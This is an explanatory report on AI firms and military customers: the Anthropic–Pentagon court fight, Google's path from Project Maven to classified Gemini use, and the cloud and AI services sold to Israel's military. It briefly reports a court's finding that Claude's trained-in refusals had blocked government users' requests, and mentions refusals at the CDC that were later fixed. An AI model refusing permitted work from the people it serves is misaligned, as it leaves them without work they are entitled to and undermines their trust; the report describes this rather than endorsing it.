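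Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It said that constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, in a passage quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

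Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she disagreed with the majority over whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

The wording of the two laws explains part of the split between the courts. The 2018 law didn't require the Pentagon to treat an American company as an adversary. But it still concerns sabotage or manipulation of a product, and a limit written openly into a contract doesn't fit either description well. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words described different threats.

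The judges were also ruling on different conduct. Lin had to consider two furious posts and a ban that covered agencies with no role in national security. The Washington court was reviewing a narrower, formal decision, which is easier to defend as an ordinary judgement about risk. Lin relied on Anthropic's inability to interfere with an installed model, while the majority relied on the refusals already trained into it, and both descriptions can be accurate. Lin treated the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a fault that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix, whereas the majority was prepared to let the Pentagon decide how much such refusals mattered in a war.

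### Where the litigation stands

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at issue | Designation under the 2010 law, Trump's federal ban, Hegseth's order to contractors | Designation under the 2018 law |
| Early ruling | 26 March: measures blocked | 8 April: designation stays in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2-1 |
| Pending | Government's appeal against the March order, which both sides had agreed to pause until the Washington ruling | Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

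On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also warns that other American firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

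The court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the same court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that the September ruling may not be final. For now, the designation under the 2018 law bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in the Pentagon's systems. Civilian agencies can use Anthropic's products again, and contractors can use them in work unrelated to the military.

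### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models. The work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Maven's users now had Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT. He said they liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster.

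Michael wrote the memo against Anthropic, so he has an interest in describing the change as painless. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce what took four hours on government systems. That comparison isn't a fair test of the models either, because the official was using GenAI.mil and complained that it couldn't build agents or connect to an email inbox.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. When that period ended at the start of September, about a tenth of the classified work had yet to be moved. The military therefore kept using Claude for months after Trump's ban, including in the Iran war. Anthropic pointed out that it was odd for the Pentagon to require it to supply Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Officials could reasonably answer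 that removing software overnight during a war would have been more dangerous than keeping it.

The government's break with Anthropic was partial. Lin cites news reports from April indicating that NASA and the NSA had begun using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one branch of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the rest of the department was removing Anthropic's models.

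Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. In May it signed agreements with eight other companies, which makes it unlikely to rely on a single model again.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers tied to the Pentagon. It put the total damage at "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about the ban, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Defense News reported that by September Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions.

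These are a litigant's estimates, and the company grew fast anyway. A loss of $5 billion would be less than a third of the revenue Anthropic reported for the third quarter. The government cited that growth as proof that the label had done little harm. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked most of the measures, so it couldn't show what the full ban would have done. Anthropic seems to have been able to afford to refuse, partly because a court protected it. A company like Palantir, which depends far more on government work, might not have survived the same treatment.

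The refusal won Anthropic some public support. Claude's phone app reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps on the weekend after the ban, and some ChatGPT users announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. The chart reflects a burst of interest but doesn't measure how many people switched permanently, and nothing suggests that the public response changed the Pentagon's plans.

### Support from employees and other outsiders

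Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to refuse the same two uses. In March, some of them filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in early March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

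Anthropic also had broad support outside the industry. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the Washington case lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former service secretaries, Catholic theologians, and groups as politically different as the Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union. It lists one brief for the Pentagon, from Thayer. Many of Anthropic's supporters were defending a company's right to speak or to decline a contract, which is a different cause from keeping AI out of weapons.

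The employees got part of what they asked for. OpenAI announced limits on both uses and revised the surveillance limit within days. The timing suggests that the outcry partly influenced the revision, but OpenAI had been discussing its terms with the Pentagon anyway. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken over his customer, but outsiders cannot check whether he was right.

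### Displacement, with some limits on paper

By December 2026, Anthropic's refusal had mostly ended in displacement, one of the four possible outcomes of an attempt to redirect AI. No known military use stopped because of the refusal. The military continued its work with other companies' models, and it switched early on Maven, the system closest to targeting.

The best argument that the dispute had a larger effect is that it made limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons a public issue, which OpenAI then had to address. If those limits hold, the Pentagon will be using AI under restrictions it originally rejected. But there is no public evidence that it used Claude for either purpose before the dispute, or has used another model for either since, so nobody can yet say whether the limits have prevented anything.

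Anthropic was also asking for less than a change in the direction of AI, since it wanted to keep supplying the armed forces, with two exceptions. Even a complete victory in court would not secure those terms, because removing the label wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept the exceptions.

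## Google from Project Maven to classified work

Anthropic's managers chose to refuse the Pentagon, but at Google in 2018 employees persuaded their managers to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and to promise not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Employees protested again, but Google went ahead.

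### What Google did for Maven

The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 (The Washington Times, 2018). Its contractors, including Google and Palantir, built computer vision software to search huge amounts of drone and satellite footage for people and objects of interest. Google's software flagged images for a person to review (SiliconANGLE, *Thousands of Google employees don’t want to help Pentagon wage war*, 2018). An analyst might have 3,000 hours of video and time to watch 30, so the software's choices largely determined what they saw.

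Google called this work "non-offensive", which fairly described flagging images, but commanders could use what the analysts found to choose targets for drone strikes. Much of the argument inside Google was about whether a company that supplies only an early step is responsible for the later ones.

### How the 2018 protest worked

The protest grew after the engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to choose people to kill. Meredith Whittaker, who then led a research group at Google and later co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, said Google would have "crossed a significant line" if no one had dissented.

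Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel Maven and to adopt, publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". By 4 April 2018 more than 3,100 people had signed, and the total later passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). The signatories also warned that Maven would damage Google's image and make it harder to compete for talent.

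The Google employees who protested Project Maven expected the objection that other companies would do the work anyway. They wrote that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). Their argument was about Google's reputation and its users' trust, so it would hold even if Google's departure made no difference to the Pentagon.

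Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company-wide meeting. A spokesman said most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain the work, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. But the number of signatures kept rising afterwards. More than a dozen employees resigned, according to a Gizmodo report cited by Asaro, a scholar who helped organise academic support for the protest.

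Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles. These ruled out weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The company said it would still work with the military, as the sociologist Antonio Casilli noted in *An open letter to tell Google* (casilli.fr, 2018). The protesters therefore got Google out of Maven but won only part of the policy they wanted, a ban on "warfare technology" that could have covered logistics and intelligence as well as weapons. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, credits the principles with Google's decision later that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

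### Maven after Google left

Maven continued after Google left. Toh and Ayoub write that the military has used capabilities developed under it to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. Maven began as a pilot and is now a "program of record", meaning it has its own long-term funding in the defence budget. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and other imagery, took over most of Maven's imagery work.

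Besides video, Maven now takes in phone locations, social media, and data from radar and infrared sensors that can detect objects through cloud and smoke. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines such sources. The Pentagon plans to raise spending on the system to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times what it originally budgeted in 2024.

After Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon moved the work to other contractors. It may have lost time or quality, but no public evidence shows how much. The change was more substantial for Google, whose published principles included its promise on weapons for more than six and a half years. Some Pentagon officials still remembered the episode in 2026.

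### How Google returned to defence work

In 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon to supply its cloud computing under a contract worth up to $9 billion. Google's principles didn't rule this out, because cloud services are not weapons, even though a customer may run targeting software on them. In 2024 staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, circulated a letter arguing that any involvement with the military or weapons makers would hurt its position as a leader in responsible AI. TIME reported that the signatories wanted Google to uphold its principles. They were thinking particularly of Google's work for Israel's military.

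On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. He argued mainly that companies needed to work with democratic governments so that democratic values would prevail as AI spread. Google now judges whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms instead of excluding whole categories of work. The company won one of the Pentagon's four prototype contracts that July.

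Hassabis later told staff that nothing had changed about the principles. Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*, replies that removing a ban is a change and that a principle has to bind a company in advance. The text of the principles did change. Hassabis could say that DeepMind's values had stayed the same while its rules became more flexible, but employees can't check a company's values the way they can check a published ban.

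### The agreement of April 2026

News of the classified agreement broke on 27 April 2026. The same day, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of the company's AI researchers had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher said the letter began with about 600 signatures and had about 1,000 a week later.

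The agreement lists domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons that people don't properly oversee, as purposes for which Google's technology "is not intended" and "should not be used". Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful government uses. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, although its unpublished parts might weaken that guarantee.

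A Google spokeswoman said the company remained committed to keeping its AI out of both uses, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*. Google may be sincere, but it has little ability to enforce that commitment. Turner guesses that the military runs Gemini on isolated servers that send Google no data. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, also thought Google had no veto and limited visibility into how the Pentagon used its models.

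Many employees didn't know about the agreement even after Google signed it, because the company never clearly announced it to them. In a memo, managers told staff that Google "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue.

### Turner's attempt to stop the deal

Turner had campaigned inside Google for two months before the agreement. He started by opposing the company's sales to immigration authorities, then shifted his focus to the Pentagon when it threatened Anthropic in February. He thought Google had learned to ignore petitions and would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but that it might care if one or two irreplaceable people were ready to leave.

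He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. In March, Dean signed the AI experts' court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times then reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that the brief had made some officials more worried about relying on Google. They remembered Maven and feared the company might pull out again.

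Turner also spent his holidays writing a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It would have banned autonomous targeting without human control and profiling people who were not under suspicion, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body would have advised on contracts within ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would have disclosed when they did. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy officials evaluate the proposal. Turner says they did not answer his messages, and Google signed before anyone gave him an assessment.

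Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign. His evidence is that the agreement contains no binding limits, and he thinks it would have if Dean had made that threat. This inference is weak because Pentagon policy required the any-lawful-use standard and Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so Google may have had to either sign or walk away. Dean left Google in August, but Turner notes that no public information connects his departure to the agreement.

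### Resignations and the union campaign

Turner resigned after the deal. So did René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, who wrote that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). When Turner published his account that summer, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the agreement.

Kirsch resigned in early October, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left about two weeks later. The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were leaving, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, but *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) quotes her as saying she came to see her project as "building the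 nice face of the devil". She objected to Google's military work for both the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday.

Liguori thinks staff have some power. In an interview for Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), she argued that models such as Gemini need constant maintenance by people who understand them, so companies "cannot afford strikes", though she added that a strike was not close. Her own campaign did not change the Pentagon agreement, but it did win a concession on DeepMind's contracts, which forbade employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. After she made this public, the company moved to amend the contracts, including for people who had already signed.

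Another DeepMind employee told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who left, in what might be a "changing of the guard". If that happens, each resignation will make the remaining staff less likely to protest. Liguori's hopes therefore depend on employees acting together while they still work there. She was part of the union campaign before she resigned.

In May, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind took their first formal step, voting 98 percent in favour of seeking union recognition, as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Only union members voted, so the result is weak evidence of support among the roughly 1,000 staff the union would represent. The members asked for an end to use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries, the return of the 2018 pledge, an independent ethics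 body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. One member said the war in Iran and the government's feud with Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon was "not a responsible partner", according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal*.

After talks with Google went badly, the CWU and another union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles recognition disputes, on 12 November to trigger a ballot. A CWU official complained that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Earlier that month, Google had agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of access, according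 to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that a vote was coming soon. Even if the unions win, they may not be able to bargain over military contracts. DeepMind argues that staff can negotiate only over matters such as hours and holidays, which has some force because British law has traditionally limited compulsory bargaining to those matters and pay. A right to refuse particular projects may be easier to win than a veto over contracts, because it concerns employees' own working conditions. But if Google can assign the work to someone else, that right would let objectors avoid the work without changing what the company builds.

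### Support for the work inside Google

Google's defence of its military work has changed over time. In 2018 Greene and the company's spokesmen played down Maven's connection to fighting. By 2026 Google said it was proud to help the armed forces, and Hassabis argued that democracies needed its technology. If Google had refused, those armed forces would still have had AI, but they might have had a worse model. If Gemini could recognise an ambulance that a rival's software misidentified as a military truck, people could die because Google refused.

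Hassabis also prefers influence from within to formal controls. He once tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. He now says such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Turner replies that executives face the same pressures as a board and have more to lose personally, and that Hassabis's say in Google's decisions produced no binding limits in the Pentagon deal. Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day in August 2026 to focus on "the big picture", as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported.

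Ordinary employees who support defence work have said much less in public than those who oppose it. Most of Google's staff signed neither the 2018 letter nor the 2026 one, but they could have agreed with management, not cared, not heard about the letters or feared for their jobs. Some critics also accept a good deal of military work. Turner signed the letter against classified contracts even though he thought a complete ban went too far.

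### Why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. Some evidence suggests that job security now matters more to them. In July 2026, 4,500 workers signed a petition for protection from layoffs, more than four times as many as had signed the letter against classified work by early May, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). But Google won its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022, before its largest layoffs, in January 2023. DeepMind, where much of the opposition arose, has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people, according to Steinhorn. Senior researchers were also leaving in 2026 for other reasons, and Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*,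 wrote that their departures raised doubts about whether the company could stay at the forefront of AI. The labour market helps explain why fewer people protested across Google, but it doesn't explain why managers felt able to ignore the researchers they most needed.

Dismissals and tighter control of internal discussion fit the dates better. Google fired the two leaders of its ethical AI team in 2020 and 2021, and 28 employees who protested against its contract with Israel in 2024. The Next Web treats the firings as a pattern that pushed staff towards a union. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest. All this made it harder to gather 4,000 signatures, though it's less clear that so many would have been enough in 2026.

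Microsoft and Amazon were already involved in Maven in 2018, and Google's employees had an answer to the argument that competitors were taking part. By April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same any-lawful-use standard, so Google could more easily defend signing by presenting the standard as normal for the industry. But Google had removed its weapons pledge a year before either company made its classified deal.

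The size of the military market is a weaker explanation for Google's return to military work than it first appears. The Next Web argues that the 2018 protest succeeded because Google didn't depend on military money, but Google still doesn't depend on it. The Pentagon initially committed less than $2 million under its 2025 prototype agreement with the company. The contracts on offer were also about as large in 2018, when Google gave up a bid for $10 billion, as in 2022, when it accepted a share of a contract worth up to $9 billion. Managers may still have expected the market to grow.

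Political pressure explains the 2026 agreement best. Google removed its pledge two weeks after Trump took office, and signed the classified deal two months after his government moved against Anthropic. Google sells a great deal to the government and faces antitrust cases, so it had much more to lose than one contract. Leaving Maven in 2018 carried no comparable risk. But fear of Trump can't explain the 2022 cloud contract, which Google won under President Biden. Its managers had apparently decided to return to defence work well before refusing became dangerous.

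The work had also changed. Maven had a name, a recognisable purpose and a contract that was due to end, so employees knew what to oppose and had months to do it. The Pentagon can use a general model on a classified network both to draft supply orders and to help pick targets, and Google may not learn of either use. According to Turner, the company's ethics review led it to stop bidding for a specific drone contract, but the company can't review uses of Gemini that the Pentagon never has to disclose.

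## Cloud and AI services for Israel's military

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell cloud computing and AI to Israel's government, including its armed forces, and employees at all three companies have campaigned against the sales. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, after journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Google and Amazon, which share a $1.2 billion government contract called Project Nimbus, have not announced similar cuts.

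### Storage, general AI and targeting systems

Cloud storage is the simplest thing these companies sell. A customer rents space on their servers and can keep anything from payroll records to intercepted calls there. The companies also rent general AI services, such as translation and face recognition, to civilian and military customers. Israel has its own systems for choosing targets, including Gospel, which suggests buildings to strike, and Lavender, which suggests people.

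An army can combine all of these. A unit might record a call in Arabic, keep it on a rented server and translate it with a commercial tool. An Israeli system might then use the translation to rate the speaker as a suspect, and an officer might order a strike. The cloud company would have stored and translated the call but not chosen the target. SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit* summarises Associated Press reporting that Israel's Defence Ministry used Microsoft's Azure cloud in a similar way, to store intelligence, translate communications and support AI systems tied to air strikes in Gaza.

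Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it sold Israel's defence ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation. It denied supplying software for surveillance or military operations, which it said armies usually write themselves or buy from defence companies. That denial could be true even if the army stored intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud, because storing them doesn't require special surveillance software.

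In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the Israeli army's computing centre, confirmed at a conference that the army was using cloud storage and AI from civilian companies in the war in Gaza. Her slides carried the logos of Amazon's and Google's cloud services, according to Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*.

The most specific report about Amazon's AI came from the Guardian in November 2026. Citing leaked documents and military sources, the newspaper reported that the army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv early in the war. The army wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, and reportedly used it to look for Israeli hostages and suspected militants. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report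 claims* also cites an earlier New York Times report that commercial face recognition in Gaza, though not necessarily Amazon's, had sometimes mistaken civilians for terrorists. Neither Amazon nor the army denied the upload. Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud, and the army declined to discuss its contracts.

Israel also has its own face recognition systems in the West Bank. Amnesty International found at least 24 surveillance devices at one checkpoint in Hebron. These systems could continue even if every American cloud company withdrew.

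### The phone calls on Azure

The Microsoft case goes back to 2015, when Palestinians previously unknown to Israel's security services carried out a wave of stabbings. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer in the West Bank, concluded that traditional methods could not predict such attacks. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". Sariel became head of Unit 8200 in 2021 and met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, late that year to discuss moving the unit's data to Azure.

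The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure, it began storing the calls of millions of people, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, from a joint investigation with The Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. Sources described a goal of "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, Israel's military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, or about 200 million hours of audio. If calls averaged three minutes, the unit would have reached that total in under six months at its target rate, so it probably fell short of the target or deleted older recordings. Dozens of other Israeli units also used Microsoft's cloud, and the leaked documents don't show how much of the data was theirs.

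Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 that the unit's archive had helped plan air strikes in Gaza and often provided grounds for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when soldiers lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, the archive was where they "find the excuse". Other sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The evidence for large-scale storage is stronger because it includes internal Microsoft documents, while only unnamed sources describe these uses.

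Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. Israel's military went further and said Microsoft was not, and had never been, working with it on data storage or processing. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own findings a few weeks later.

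### Protest, investors and two reviews

Microsoft was already under pressure from its staff. Hossam Nasr, who worked on Azure, helped start the No Azure for Apartheid campaign. In October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft dismissed him by phone the next day, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at Microsoft's annual conference.

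That month Microsoft published the results of its first review, for which it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees. They found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on clouds that other companies ran for Israel. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from a business and human rights institute, suggests that the review was also weakened because the best-informed employees had told the reviewers the least.

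Investors had little power over the outcome. In July 2025, 60 of them asked Microsoft to examine how it dealt with customers who misused its AI, but they held $80 million in shares, about 0.002 percent of the company. That December, after the partial cut-off, shareholders rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess its human rights checks, as The National (2026) reported.

The investigation into Unit 8200 appeared on 6 August 2025. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. At the end of the month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired two of the employees involved, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

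### The services Microsoft ended

Microsoft's customer privacy rules barred the reviewers from opening Israel's files, so they read Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents instead. These supported parts of the press investigation, including evidence that the Defence Ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, because its policy was not to provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

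Microsoft has never published a list of the services it disabled, and EFF, a digital rights group, complained about this in May 2026. The company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and kept selling software, cloud services and AI, including translation, to the Defence Ministry. Madhyamam (2026), an Indian newspaper citing Middle East Eye, reported that Microsoft had signed a $125 million contract with the ministry in 2024.

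The recordings probably still exist. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. By May 2026, Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as office software. No public evidence shows that Unit 8200 stopped recording the calls, so the surveillance appears to have moved rather than ended.

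A refusal by every cloud company might have had more effect, but the unit's officers disagreed about how much it needed those companies. Sariel thought the data was too vast for military servers. Another source told +972 that buying servers would have been much cheaper than renting Microsoft's. If that source was right, the unit could have continued the project without any cloud company.

The affair had more known effects on Microsoft than on Unit 8200. In spring 2026, a team from Microsoft's headquarters went to Israel to investigate other military units' use of its services and claims that local managers had not been open about it. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May, and Microsoft France took over supervision of the office. The company's announcement praised his record. No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to cover up its actions, according to The National.

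In its final account of the affair, Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and has given employees a way to report concerns anonymously. It is also reviewing how it handles security clearances abroad. The review could be important because an employee who has promised secrecy to a foreign government may be unable to tell headquarters what that government is doing.

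The dispute over what Microsoft still supplies continues. On 7 December 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate the company over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work or medical care. According to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, the groups rely on a whistleblower's records, which show servers in the Netherlands handling the app's security functions.

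### Project Nimbus

Israel awarded the Nimbus contract to Google and Amazon in 2021, passing over Microsoft. The two companies agreed to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to public bodies. Breese reports that they also agreed not to shut the services down or deny them to particular parts of the government. Leaked Finance Ministry documents, described in an investigation that The Wire republished, show that the companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) separately reported that Google's general terms don't cover the deal.

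Another clause protects Israel's data from foreign courts and governments. If a French court, for example, made Google hand over Israeli data, Google would send Israel's Finance Ministry a coded payment that identified France. This "winking mechanism", as The Jerusalem Post calls it, would let Israel learn of an order even if Google could not openly disclose it.

Google told reporters that it does not aim its Israeli work at secret or especially sensitive military tasks involving weapons or spying, Breese notes. But Israel's Finance Ministry announced Nimbus as a service for the government and "the defense establishment", according to a statement quoted by Biometric Update. Israel's military has also publicly credited Nimbus with helping in the war, according to EFF. Google's statement could still be accurate if the military used Nimbus only for less sensitive work, but Google has given up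 the power to ensure that. Its training documents for Nimbus covered face detection, object tracking and software meant to judge emotions from pictures, speech and writing. The documents show that these tools were available to Israel, but not whether the military used them.

Employees at Google and Amazon have campaigned against Nimbus for years, partly through a group called No Tech for Apartheid. The campaign continued after Google fired 28 protesters in 2024, and it has spread beyond the company. In June 2026, many graduating students walked out of a speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Israelnetz's *Google und Israel* (2026). After the report about the 3.5 million photographs, Amazon employees started a petition to end sales of face recognition to Israel, according to Saunders's *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*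 (2026). Nimbus continues, and Google and Amazon appear to have gained some of the work that Microsoft lost.

### Why Microsoft acted and Google did not

Staff protest can't explain the difference by itself, because Google's employees protested too and both companies dismissed people. IHRB attributes Microsoft's decision to journalism and the legal review rather than internal criticism. The dates support this, since months of protest produced a review that cleared the company, while a detailed press investigation led to the cut-off in seven weeks. But IHRB may underrate insiders, because the investigation relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and the earlier protests had made the report harder for managers to ignore.

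The contracts are a better explanation. Microsoft sold to the Defence Ministry under its standard terms, which forbid mass surveillance, so it could present the cut-off as enforcing an agreement Israel had already accepted. If Google cut off service, it would probably be breaking its contract. It could still do so and face the consequences, but its managers would need a much stronger reason than Microsoft's did.

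Microsoft kept most of the data in the Netherlands, where European privacy law applied, and Globes and IHRB write that the company worried about its legal exposure there. Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned in 2022 that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead courts to restrict cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. The data centres that Google and Amazon built in Israel reduce that risk, but don't remove it for companies that also do business in Europe.

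Campaigners against Nimbus also had less precise evidence than Microsoft's critics for most of this period. They could point to what Google's tools could do, whereas Microsoft's critics could name a military unit, a type of data and the country where it was stored. The photographs on Amazon's servers are comparably specific evidence. If Amazon continues to supply Rekognition to Israel's army after this report, that will suggest the contract and the location of the data matter more than the quality of the evidence.

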